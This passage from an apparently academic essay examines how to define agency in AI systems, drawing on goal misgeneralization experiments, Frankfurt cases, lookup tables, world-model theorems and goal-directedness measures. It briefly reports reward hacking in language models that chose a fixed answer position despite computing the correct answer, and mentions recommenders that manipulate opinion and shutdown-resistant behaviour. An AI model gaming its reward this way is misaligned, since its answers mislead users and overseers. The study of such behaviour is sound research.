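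Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the network was heading for the end wall or just moving right. They made the wall permeable, and the character ran through it all 114 times it got there. The network's critic, the part that predicts reward, gave its highest predictions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to those predictions. So the two parts of the network had learned different substitutes for the coin, moving right for the policy and reaching the wall for the critic.

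*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the problem in general terms. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both under every training condition. In CoinRun, running to the end was the best way to get the coin on every training level, so the network could earn the reward without learning about coins. The mouse experimenter who could vary q only between 0.6 and 0.95 faced the same ambiguity when trying to infer the mouse's goal, since a mouse that wants cheese and one that always turns right behave the same throughout that range.

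Adding training levels that separate the goals helps. Langosco and colleagues found that the network did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the result, found that if the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, the network learned to find it anywhere in a level.

A few such levels are not always enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues built three maze games with a mouse for *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). In two of the games, standard training kept producing the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, the threshold was about 1%. They explain that if only 1% of levels distinguish the goals, a policy that pursues the wrong one loses at most 1% of the possible reward, and training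 may not be precise enough to correct such a small loss.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to train more often on levels where the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible score. In a maze game where the cheese was usually in one corner, this worked when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese elsewhere. The same idea could make tests for agency more efficient, although they don't propose that use. An experimenter could look for environments in which a system that wanted the cheese would lose most by carrying on as before, rather than trying every possible environment.

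### No goal, or a different one?

The network keeps running right when the coin is moved, which could mean that it isn't an agent, or that it is an agent with a different goal. Moving the coin can't distinguish between these explanations, because an agent whose goal is to get as far right as possible shouldn't change its policy when the coin moves. Applying the adaptation criterion to that goal requires changing something that affects how the network can get to the right.

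The network trained by Langosco and colleagues would probably fail the test if the left and right buttons were swapped, though they didn't try this. It chose each action from the current image alone, with no memory of earlier ones, so it would likely keep pressing the button that used to move the character right and end up against the left-hand wall. In that case it isn't an agent on the adaptation criterion, whichever goal we attribute to it. The experiments with randomly placed coins show that the training process, however, does respond to where the coin is.

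Langosco and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they use a definition by Laurent Orseau and colleagues that judges a system by its actual behaviour. It compares how probable a system's path would be if the system were pursuing one of many possible goals and if it were a simple device following an input-output rule. They tried this on paths across a grid. Paths that led to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. The probability was only 0.07 for paths that imitated a system which had memorised a single route and wandered about when it started elsewhere. The calculation therefore distinguished skilled behaviour from confusion, but the researchers constructed the paths themselves and never changed what a move did.

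Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, also support the idea of a different goal by looking inside a network. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network on mazes with the cheese near the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues tested it on about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and that corner, and it reached the cheese in roughly 71% of them. It was more likely to go for cheese that was close by. They found eleven channels halfway through the network whose activity tracked the cheese's position. They could often send the network toward a spot they chose by changing just one of 32,768 numbers. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

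Trained networks can also have fairly consistent preferences. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 networks to reach particular coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects, many of which the networks had never seen. For each network, they gave every object a score, so that the probability of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores. The scores correctly predicted the network's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairs not used to calculate them. Preferences from a first stage of training often survived a second stage with a different target.

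These results make "a different goal" a useful description, because people can use it to predict the networks' behaviour well. But the experimenters only moved or replaced the targets, and didn't change the effects of the networks' actions. A network that heads for whatever it sees, like the mouse that follows the sign, could produce all of these results with one fixed rule.

The description is much less useful for some language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on multiple-choice mathematics questions whose correct answer was always option A, then tested them with the correct answers in random positions. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A about 99% of the time and was right about 26% of the time, which is close to chance. Larger models in the same family mostly did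 not do this. Some models worked out the correct number and then chose A anyway. Saying that Qwen2.5-1.5B had acquired the goal of choosing A predicts nothing except that it chooses A. The CoinRun network, by contrast, had to vary its jumps to get past different obstacles, so knowing where it was heading helps to predict what it would do on a new level.

### Frankfurt's hidden backup

Philosophers have a parallel debate about moral responsibility. Many had assumed that a person is responsible for what she did only if she could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility*, argued against this. In his best-known story, which *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Significance of the First Impression* retells, Black wants Jones to do something but would rather not reveal his own involvement. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and will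 step in only if Jones is clearly going to decide against it. Jones decides by himself to do it, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems responsible because Black played no part in what he did.

Frankfurt was writing about responsibility, so using his story against the adaptation criterion goes beyond the existing debate. Imagine a mouse with a hidden device that detects when it is about to head left and turns it right instead. While the cheese is mostly on the right, the mouse heads right to get the cheese and the device stays idle. When the cheese moves, the mouse learns this and starts to head left, but the device turns it right. The mouse therefore heads right in every experiment, so it fails the test for agency. Yet before the cheese moved, it headed right for the same reason as a mouse without a device.

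One response to Frankfurt, which *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls the "flicker of freedom", is that Black needs some early sign of what Jones is about to decide. Jones could have given a different sign, so he had an alternative. This alternative may seem too slight to matter for responsibility, but it is useful to an experimenter. A modeller who adds a variable for the mouse's inclination will see it shift when the cheese moves. If interventions are unrestricted, the experimenter can also make the mouse turn according to its inclination, which amounts to switching the device off. The mouse then heads left, and the test classifies it as an agent. The device causes a wrong result only if the modeller doesn't know about it or can't disable it.

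Some philosophers reject Frankfurt's argument. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* holds that his stories shouldn't persuade anyone who starts from the common-sense view that responsibility requires an alternative. The mouse example doesn't depend on who is right, because it assumes only that an idle device doesn't change why the mouse turned right.

### Whether some response is enough

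Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of a book first published in 1998, give an influential answer to Frankfurt's problem. They hold that responsibility requires *guidance control*, which roughly means that the action comes from the person's own mechanism and that this mechanism is weakly responsive to reasons. By "mechanism" they mean the process that actually led to the action, such as ordinary deliberation, and not a mechanism variable in a causal graph. To apply their condition to Jones, we keep his actual process of deciding, leave Black out, and ask whether there is at least one situation in which that process, given a good reason to do otherwise, would have led him to do otherwise.

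Fischer and Ravizza don't discuss agency in the adaptation criterion's sense, but their condition can naturally be applied to it. A system would meet the weaker criterion if the process behind its actions would produce a new policy in response to at least one change in the actions' effects that the system could learn about. The table applies this to the examples.

| System | What it ignored | A change it would respond to |
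|---|---|---|
| Mouse tested with q from 0.6 to 0.95 | Small moves of the cheese | Cheese mostly on the left |
| Auction bidder | Her rivals' bids | Winners paying their own bids |
| Slow-learning mouse | 500 runs with the cheese moved | More than 1,000 such runs |
| Maria, who never lies | Rewards and punishments | A nod coming to mean no |
| Shop that reports thieves | Late arrival of the police | Thieves ceasing to care, which the formal procedure misses |
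| Mouse with a hidden device | Cheese moved to the left | The same move with the device off |
| CoinRun network | The coin's position | Probably none |

With the weaker condition, the criterion therefore avoids most of these counterexamples. The change also weakens the criterion less than it seems to, because the formal procedure already draws an edge based on a single pair of settings. But the criterion excludes a paramecium that can't learn and a rat whose habit nothing would change. Anyone who thinks these act as agents will still find it too strict.

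Responding to a single reason can also be too little for moral responsibility. According to *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014), Fischer and Ravizza came to require that the mechanism behind an action recognise reasons regularly, but still required only a weak tendency to act on them; Alfred Mele objected that this weak tendency is not enough. A man might be so afraid of open spaces that he would leave his house only if it were on fire. He would respond to that one reason, but it is doubtful that he is to blame for missing a wedding next door. The example is less troubling for agency, because a man who would run from a fire is certainly an agent, whether or not he is responsible for missing the wedding.

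A more troubling case is a mouse that heads left when p is exactly 0.75 and q is exactly 0.37, and right at all other settings. Heading left happens to be better at that one setting, so the mouse passes the formal tests, even though it goes the wrong way when q is 0.36 or 0.1. Fischer and Ravizza require a regular pattern in how an agent recognises reasons. A similar requirement for agency, that the system's responses across many settings make sense in terms of one goal, would exclude this mouse. That seems a sensible addition, but how regular the pattern must be is then a matter of degree.

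It can also be unclear which process to keep fixed. If the device that turns the mouse right grew in its brain before birth, we might count the device as part of the mouse's decision process, and then nothing would make that process send the mouse left.

*Reasons Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* discusses an objection from Carolina Sartorio that applies to the whole approach. On Fischer and Ravizza's view, responsibility depends on what actually led to the action. But how a mechanism would behave in other situations isn't part of what actually happened, so it is hard to see how it could make someone responsible. By the same reasoning, what a mouse would do if the cheese moved can't make its present turn the act of an agent. A defender of the criterion can concede this and reply that the mouse turned right because of how it had learned to choose. Its response to a move of the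 cheese is evidence of how that learning works, just as a glass breaking when dropped is evidence that it was already fragile.

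## Non-agents that would pass the test

A litre of water becomes deeper when it is poured from a wide dish into a tall jug. Nobody thinks the water does this for a purpose, so changing in response to new surroundings can't be enough for agency. The influence test is the part of Kenton and colleagues' causal definition that excludes the water.

### Water and sand

The depth of the water in a vessel can affect whether a bird can drink. The vessel's shape helps determine which depths the bird can reach, so it is part of the mechanism of drinking. Swapping a dish for a jug changes both that mechanism and the depth, which gives a mechanism edge from drinking to depth. Drinking has no further effects in this model, so the edge passes the own-sake test. It fails the influence test. If a net over the vessel stops the bird from drinking at any depth, the water is still deeper in the jug than in the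 dish. The depth still changes with the vessel even when it can't affect drinking, so it isn't a decision. A weathercock also fails, because it turns with the wind whether or not its turning affects anything.

Kenton and colleagues assume without proof that every non-agent fails like this. They build the assumption into their correctness theorem by allowing terminal edges to point only to decisions. A stream in a sand tray suggests how the assumption could be false.

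Water runs down a tray and splits around a stone. The left bed is loose sand and the right bed is firm clay. The water wears the sand away faster, so the left channel deepens, and after an hour most of the water goes left. If someone resets the tray with the sand and clay swapped, most of it goes right. If both beds are sand or both are clay, most of the water goes right, because the tray tilts slightly that way.

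A modeller who records only which side of a stream carries most of the water, and how much material it erodes, will find an edge that passes both tests. Which side carries most of the water depends on the materials, but only when the side affects the amount of erosion. The procedure would therefore label the side as a decision and the erosion as a utility, treating the stream as an agent that aims to erode its bed.

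A defender could add the depth of each channel to the model and then dig one channel by hand. The water would follow the dug channel even though its own flow had no effect on the depth. The defender could conclude that the stream just runs wherever the tray is lowest. That seems right, but a similar argument could be used against a mouse. The channels store the results of earlier flow, as the mouse's memory stores the results of earlier runs. If someone edited the mouse's memory, the mouse would follow the edited memory regardless of what its turns achieved, and we wouldn't conclude that it isn't an agent.

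A milder response is that the stream has a tiny amount of agency. MacDermott and colleagues hold that agency comes in degrees along several dimensions. They consider adaptation the most important, but also include how many options a system has, how consistent its goal is across decisions, and whether it preserves itself. They rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, and the stream would presumably come near the bottom. This response fits most people's intuitions, but accepting it means giving up the claim that adaptation alone separates agents from everything else.

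### Is a click predictor an agent?

Kenton and colleagues discuss a content recommender that raises the same question about real software. It uses a model of the user to predict which content will get the most clicks, then shows that content. Suppose it can show calm videos, which bring 3 clicks per visit, or angry ones, which bring 4 because they stir users up. The model has learned these numbers from past clicks, so the recommender shows angry videos. Then users tire of the angry videos, which now bring only 2 clicks. When the company refits the model to the new data, its prediction for angry videos falls to 2, and the recommender switches to calm ones.

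The predictions and the recommendations have both responded to the users. To apply the influence test to the predictions, suppose the company shows videos at random but still refits the model every night. The prediction for angry videos still falls to 2. It follows the users' reactions whether or not anything depends on it, so it isn't a decision in this model. The recommender, however, would have no reason to switch if predicted clicks were the same for both kinds of video and rose or fell together. It therefore counts as an agent whose utility is predicted clicks.

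The answer changes if the modeller adds a variable for how accurate the predictions are. Fitting adjusts the predictions to reduce a penalty for error. If the company penalised overestimates more than underestimates, fitting would produce lower predictions. If the penalty were the same whatever the model predicted, fitting would have no basis for adjusting the predictions. The predictions now count as a decision and accuracy as a utility, as they do for the critic in an actor-critic system. But the agent is the model together with the process that refits it, because a model that the company has stopped refitting would keep predicting 4 clicks for angry videos indefinitely.

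Treating the recommender, the model and the refitting as one system is more useful for someone worried about manipulation. If the predictions were held fixed, the recommender wouldn't respond to changes in how users react, and the model alone doesn't choose videos. Together they will find and show whatever has started to get clicks, including content that does so by changing people's opinions.

Researchers use diagrams to check what an AI system has an incentive to influence. Kenton and colleagues conclude that these diagrams are reliable only if no mechanism, except a decision's, responds to another. They think this condition is often reasonable, but it fails whenever a system relies on a model that someone keeps refitting to people's behaviour, as recommenders usually do.

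### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a sensible conversation but that he thought was not intelligent. Its programmers list every possible conversation, up to some length, in which one side's replies are sensible. Whatever the other person types, the machine finds a listed conversation that began the same way and types the next line.

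A mouse on the ice could also follow a lookup table. Each run has four possible results, since the mouse ends up on the left or the right and either finds cheese or doesn't. For every possible sequence of results, someone works out which way an ideal learner would turn next and writes the answer in the table. The mouse looks up its history and turns accordingly. If the cheese moves, the results change, so the mouse reaches different rows of the table and soon heads left.

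After every history, this mouse turns the same way as the ideal learner, so no experiment with the ice and the cheese can tell them apart. The causal procedure uses only the results of such experiments, so it must classify both the same way. So must any other criterion that depends only on behaviour, even if it includes how a system would behave in circumstances that never arise. Block designed his example to challenge a criterion of this kind, which defined intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever comes up, not just a record of sensible responses.

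Most lookup tables would fail the test. Chess programs use tables that list the best move for every position with only a few pieces left. If someone changed how bishops move, the tables would keep giving the old moves. The mouse's table passes because it has rows for histories in which the effects of turning had changed.

Such a table can be small, because the formal test doesn't require a long history. The mouse that reads p and q from signs and combines them correctly passes when the signs count as part of the environment. Its whole rule fits in a table with four rows, one for each combination of p and q being above or below 0.5, with heading right as the default if either equals 0.5. A table covering long histories might be impossible to build, since there are 4ⁿ possible histories after n runs. By n = 133, it would need roughly as many rows as there are atoms in the observable universe.

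Accepting these tables as agents makes some sense if the aim is to predict what they do. Someone who assumes that the mouse with the giant table wants cheese will predict its turns correctly. A table that stored a clever reply to every attempt to switch it off would be as hard to switch off as the agent it was copied from.

If we accept these tables as agents, passing the test no longer shows that a system thinks, weighs options or acts for reasons. The argument for the criterion was that a system that acts for reasons will adapt, but the tables show that a system can adapt without acting for reasons. Somebody did work out the answers, but only while filling in the rows.

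In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like architecture. The tables show that it doesn't logically imply one. But several recent theorems show that the policy of a system that adapts well enough to enough changes must at least contain a good deal of information about its environment.

### Adapting to every shift

As *Robust agents learn causal world models* points out, the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) allows trivial cases and is much weaker than the claim it is often quoted as proving, that whatever controls a system well must have a model of it. The paper's own theorem concerns a harder task and has a clearer conclusion.

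It concerns a system that makes one decision to achieve a high utility, a number that depends on the decision and on the environment. Researchers change the environment through *local interventions*, which alter a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value or adding 2 to it. They can also use mixtures, such as making it rain with probability 0.3 and otherwise doing nothing. The system knows which change σ they have made. The theorem has three main assumptions:

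- The decision affects the utility directly, but not through anything else in the environment.
- No single policy is best for every possible state of the environment.
- After every local intervention or mixture σ, the system's policy has low *regret*, which is the average utility it loses compared with the best policy. In symbols, E[U | policy for σ] ≥ E[U | best policy for σ] − δ.

The conclusion is that, for almost all such tasks, someone who knows the utility function and the system's policies can reconstruct a causal model of everything that influences the utility, including which variables cause which and with what probabilities. The model is exact if δ = 0. If δ is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to δ, and some weak causal links may be missing. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that makes the utility more erratic without changing its average.

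The proof works by finding the points at which the best decision changes. Suppose a woman must choose boots or sandals before crossing a lawn, and wants only to wear boots if the grass is wet and sandals if it is dry. We want to find r, the probability that rain makes the grass wet. We tell her that with probability w someone will make it rain, and that otherwise someone will dry the grass. The grass will then be wet with probability wr, so boots are better when wr is above 0.5. If she switches from sandals to boots at w = 0.625, then r = 0.5 ÷ 0.625 = 0.8.

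A similar series of questions gives the probability that the grass is wet without rain. If it is 0.1, rain makes a difference, and we can draw an arrow from rain to wet grass. The general proof uses the same method, starting with the variables that directly affect utility and working back through their causes. So a single choice of footwear, observed under enough different conditions, can reveal causes that the woman never sees when she chooses.

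The result doesn't cover the mouse on the ice, because the mouse's turn changes its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to tasks where actions change the environment, such as those of a factory robot that moves around and handles tools. This matters for the adaptation criterion because most of the systems it is meant to sort act on their environment.

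### Pursuing every goal

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) vary the goal instead of the environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, and that the system can see the current state and get from any state to any other. They also assume that the system has at least two actions and that the probabilities of their results never change. The system receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

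Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. If n is greater than 1, the system's policy determines an estimate of P whose error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For example, P is 0.75 for a mouse that heads right on the original ice. If the mouse can handle goals of 101 steps with δ = 0.1, its policy determines P to within about 0.065. With goals of 1,001 steps, the error is at most about 0.02. A system that is competent at long tasks must therefore have accurate information, even if it often fails.

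The proof uses either-or goals. We ask the mouse to head right from the middle square 100 times, returning to the middle after each attempt. Before it starts, it must commit to ending up on the right either at most r times or more than r times. When r is small, "more than r" is the better choice. As we raise r, a perfect mouse switches to "at most r" at r = 75, the median number of successes, so we can infer that P is about 0.75. An imperfect mouse may switch a little early or late, and the error bound allows for this.

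Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for goals that must be met at the next step. A system can be perfect at all such goals while its policy gives no useful bound on the probabilities, because it only has to pick the action most likely to work. In an experiment, they trained systems in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every system failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the models the researchers extracted were still accurate on average, and more accurate for systems that could handle longer goals.

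This theorem is less relevant to the adaptation criterion than its title suggests. It covers only cases where the effects of actions never change, so a system could satisfy all its assumptions and still keep acting as before when someone reversed the effect of its movements. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. If two things always change together, a system may plan perfectly without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know which is the cause once someone intervenes on one of them.

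### Bets and memory

Both theorems assume that the system does well in every case, and the 2025 theorem also assumes that it can see everything relevant. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes these assumptions. Its results require only low regret on average, and they allow for systems that act partly at random and see only part of their environment.

He reduces prediction to bets on whether something will happen after a given series of actions. If the better bet wins with probability 0.5 + m, and the system makes the worse bet with probability w, the fraction of its possible success that it loses is

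regret = w × 4m ÷ (1 + 2m).

When the better bet wins 75% of the time, m is 0.25, so a system with a regret of 0.1 makes the wrong bet 15% of the time. Low average regret therefore limits how often a system can bet wrongly, unless the two bets are almost equally likely to win.

The same reasoning applies to memory. Suppose a mouse is in the middle square and can't see the cheese. After one history the cheese is on the left 75% of the time, and after another it is on the right 75% of the time. If both histories leave the mouse's memory in the same state, it must bet the same way after both. However it bets, it wins half the time on average instead of three-quarters, a regret of one third. A mouse that does better must have a memory that distinguishes the two histories.

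Nayebi also shows that a system that always makes the better of two bets will bet the same way whether an event's true probability is 0.7 or 0.8, so we can't tell from its bets which is correct. To tell, we have to offer it a choice between the event and lotteries with various chances of winning, much as the woman chose her footwear at various values of w. The causal test has the same limitation, since the adaptive mouse turns the same way at q = 0.7 as at q = 0.8.

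### Do the theorems answer Block?

Suppose someone filled in a giant table with the actions of a system that meets the assumptions of Richens and colleagues. We could look up the either-or goals in the table, find that the listed action switches at r = 75, and conclude that P is about 0.75. So the table contains a world model in the theorem's sense. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes the model, not that the system uses it to plan. *Robust agents learn causal world models* likewise describes the policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model.

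A printed tide table is a more familiar example. A patient reader could use it to work out how the moon's position affects the sea, but the table itself doesn't work anything out. The theorems show that a system can't adapt widely without containing some information about how its environment works. This doesn't answer Block's objection, because he could agree that his machine contained a great deal of information about conversation and still deny that it was intelligent.

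The causal procedure can identify an agent from a single switch, whereas the theorems require good performance across a very wide range of changes or goals. A definition that required low regret over such a range would exclude the smaller counterexamples. The mouse's four-row table shows only whether p and q are above or below 0.5, so the mouse couldn't choose correctly between "at most 60 times" and "more than 60 times". The stream in the sand tray can't take on a new goal at all.

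Giant lookup tables would still pass a test that required adaptation to a wide range of changes, though nobody could build a table that covered such a range. Any physical system that passed would have to produce its answers from something far smaller than a complete list, so real systems that adapt widely probably have some internal structure for working out their responses. Neither this argument nor the theorems show that the structure resembles human planning. A model also wouldn't be enough for agency without something that acts on it, since a program that only forecasts the weather may have an excellent model of the atmosphere.

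The direct way to find out whether a system uses its model is to intervene inside it. If we change one row of the table, the mouse's behaviour changes after only one history. If we change a learner's estimate of q, its behaviour changes after many histories, in a way that makes sense given the new estimate. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello. When they altered the network's internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when that board couldn't have come up in training.

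Richens and colleagues warn that such experiments can be circular. If we count something as a model only when the system responds sensibly to every change in it, we have already assumed that the system adapts to interventions, which implies a causal model by the 2024 theorem. This is a problem for proving that a system contains the information, but it matters less for Block's question. The table certainly contains the information, and editing a single row is enough to show that the mouse doesn't use it to work out its other turns.

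## Definitions that do not require adaptation

AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading human player at Go in 2016, included a neural network that could play at a high level without looking ahead. Its weights stopped changing when training ended. If someone had then reversed the rules so that the player with less territory won, the network would presumably have kept playing for more territory. Yet assuming that it was trying to win was an excellent way to predict its moves. People who want to count such a network as an agent can use a definition based on how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour, or on how reliably the system reaches some outcome.

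### The intentional stance

Dennett set out the predictive approach in *Intentional Systems* (1971). To take the *intentional stance* toward a chess player, we assume that she is rational, work out what she should believe and want in her position, and expect her to make the move that would best get her what she wants. An *intentional system* is anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict in this way. For Dennett, whether something counts as an intentional system depends on who is predicting it and how. Some computers therefore qualify, as Stephen Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), whether or not we think they really have beliefs or desires.

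The word "usefully" keeps the definition from including everything. Dennett notes that we could suppose the lectern in his lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. We would then correctly predict that it won't move, but we already expected that. The definition also excludes the rock in the pipe, because supposing that it wants to stop the water doesn't help us predict anything we didn't already expect of a rock.

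The mouse that always turns right is harder to classify. As long as the cheese stays on the right, "it wants the cheese" and "it turns right" predict the same behaviour, but the first description fails if someone moves the cheese. Whether the mouse counts as an agent therefore depends on whether a useful prediction has to cover situations that may never arise.

Dennett seems to have wanted predictions that still hold after at least some changes. He imagined a Martian who predicts events on Earth by calculating the motion of every particle, and a human who overhears one side of a phone call and predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying a bottle of wine. The human's prediction would still come true if the driver took another road or found the first shop closed. In a passage in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett says that the patterns behind such predictions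 persist by "absorbing physical perturbations and variations". The intentional stance is therefore especially useful for systems that adapt, but it doesn't require adaptation and is also useful for a Go network whose rules never change.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They call a system a *device* if we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* if we describe it by what it optimises. An observer starts with even odds between the two, watches the inputs x and outputs y, and calculates

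P(agent | x, y) = M(agent) ÷ [M(agent) + M(device)].

M(agent) is the probability of the observed outputs under the agent hypothesis, averaged over all the goals the observer considers. M(device) is the corresponding probability under the device hypothesis, averaged over rules. Each goal and rule has a weight. In the most general version, one whose description is ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^−ℓ, so those with shorter descriptions count for more. The model allows agents to take a wrong action with some probability.

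By this reasoning, a stone is a device, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola when thrown and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20°C" are about equally short. The AlphaGo network counts as an agent because its goal takes only a few words to state, while its rule is mostly a huge list of weights.

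Orseau and colleagues tested the calculation on the path of a triangle through a grid with four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. Each possible rule chose the next move based on the previous move and the kind of square ahead. A rule assigned one of four moves to each of the 24 combinations of these, so there were 4²⁴ possible rules, or about 280 trillion.

| Path of the triangle | Favoured description | Approximate odds |
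|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy path to a balloon gave stronger evidence of agency than the direct path, because the balloon was hard to reach. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. This path was evidence for an agent if the observer allowed for agents that change their goals. Otherwise, it was evidence for a device.

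The experimenters could make the triangle follow any path, so it had no policy of its own. The odds therefore describe the paths, and we can't ask what the triangle would have done in another grid.

The calculation also has trouble distinguishing agents from devices because any adaptive system follows some larger fixed rule. That rule can include a goal and a procedure for pursuing it, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising rules that take a long time to compute. They note that almost everything might then look like an agent, and propose an extra penalty on goals to compensate. The odds therefore depend partly on how the observer sets the penalties.

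Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. The first is that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, the rule describing its behaviour is already so short that a goal can't give a shorter description. Suppose an observer of the mouse on the ice considers two goals, getting the cheese and avoiding it, and two rules, always left and always right, all with equal weight. The cheese is usually on the right, and the mouse heads right 100 times. One goal and one rule each predict this exactly, so M(agent) and M(device) are both ½. The probability that the mouse is an agent is therefore ½, and it would still be ½ after another thousand such runs.

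Suppose someone moves the cheese to the left and gives the mouse time to learn this. If the mouse switches to heading left, only the goal of getting the cheese predicts all its behavior, and the probability rises to 1. If it keeps heading right, only a rule does, and the probability falls to 0. A longer list of rules would make these probabilities less extreme. But the calculation can distinguish a mouse that switches from one that doesn't only after someone runs the kind of experiment that the adaptation criterion requires.

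The other objection is that the calculation may count accidental optimality, as in the rock, as agency. That risk seems smaller than Kenton and colleagues suggest, because "it stays the same size" is about as short as "it blocks the water", so the odds are roughly even. A plaster cast is a better counterexample. Listing every bump on its surface might take thousands of numbers, but "it fills the mould" is very short if the observer already knows the mould's shape. The calculation would therefore favour calling the cast an agent, even though set plaster keeps its shape when someone swaps the mould for another.

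### Scoring the mouse

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing would. They call the result *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For each level of success that is possible, they take the policy that achieves it while being otherwise as random as possible. When there is a single decision, this policy π_β chooses each action with a probability proportional to

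exp(β × expected utility of the action).

At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the policy chooses the best action more and more reliably. If there are k possible actions, the score is

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(action | observations) − log(1/k)],

where E is an average over what the system really observes and does. If there are several decisions, their terms are added together.

Suppose a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and heads toward it 80% of the time. The cheese is on each side equally often, and the utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if not. The best fit is β = log 2, which predicts that the mouse heads toward the cheese with probability 2 ÷ (2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability of its choices is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½ = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads toward the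 cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, or log 2, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

Now take a mouse that always turns left. Let c be the share of runs in which the cheese is on the left, which is also how often the mouse happens to head toward it. If the goal predicts heading toward the cheese with probability s, the average log probability is

c log s + (1 − c) log(1 − s).

This is highest when s = c, so the score is log 2 + c log c + (1 − c) log(1 − c).

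| Cheese on the left | Score of the mouse that always turns left |
|---|---|
| 50% of runs | 0 |
| 80% of runs | 0.19 |
| 90% of runs | 0.37 |
| 100% of runs | 0.69 |

The mouse does the same thing in every row. When the cheese is on the left 80% of the time, this mouse gets the same score as the one that watches the cheese and follows it 80% of the time. When the cheese is always on the left, the mouse gets the maximum score.

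This is because MEG compares the goal only with random guessing. The rule "it always turns left" would predict this mouse perfectly, but MEG leaves it out of the comparison, whereas Orseau and colleagues' calculation would include it.

The mouse on the ice can't see the cheese, so heading right is the best choice at the original settings, and a mouse that always heads right scores 0.69, just like the adaptive one. If someone moves the cheese to the left, the mouse that always heads right makes the worst choice every time but still scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of counting such scores as negative, which would make this one −0.69. A thermostat also gets the maximum score, and keeps it after someone rewires the heater to cool the room.

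Suppose a modeller distinguishes ten sizes of rock, and only one fits the pipe exactly. A rock of that size gets the maximum goal-directedness score, log 10 = 2.30. With a hundred sizes it would score 4.61, so the score rises when the rock is measured more finely. But if the pipe is equally likely to have any of ten widths and the rock fits only one of them, the score is 0.

MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. On that reading, the rock's score is less absurd. A rock of random size would fit the pipe one time in ten, so the good fit is some evidence against chance, though not evidence that the rock would fit another pipe.

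The measure partly resembles the causal test. A system scores zero toward an outcome it can't affect, because every policy does equally well and knowing the goal doesn't help predict behavior. But the measure has no counterpart to the own-sake test. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system affects one thing only through another, it scores at least as high toward the second as toward the first. The mouse on the ice therefore can't score lower toward its position than toward the cheese, even if it cares about its position only as a way to get cheese.

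### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. A program starts in the top left corner and has to reach a goal in the top right corner, which is worth 10 points. The rest of the top row is a cliff, where each square subtracts 10 points, and all other squares subtract 1. With probability 0.3, wind moves the program one square further up than its chosen move would. The researchers applied the measure to each policy using the actual reward function and using the one that best fitted the policy's behaviour, which they searched for with a small neural network.

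The first test used increasingly random policies. When a policy acted randomly 10% of the time, it scored 2.4 toward the actual reward and 26.1 toward the best-fitting reward. At 80%, the scores fell to 0.001 and 0.10.

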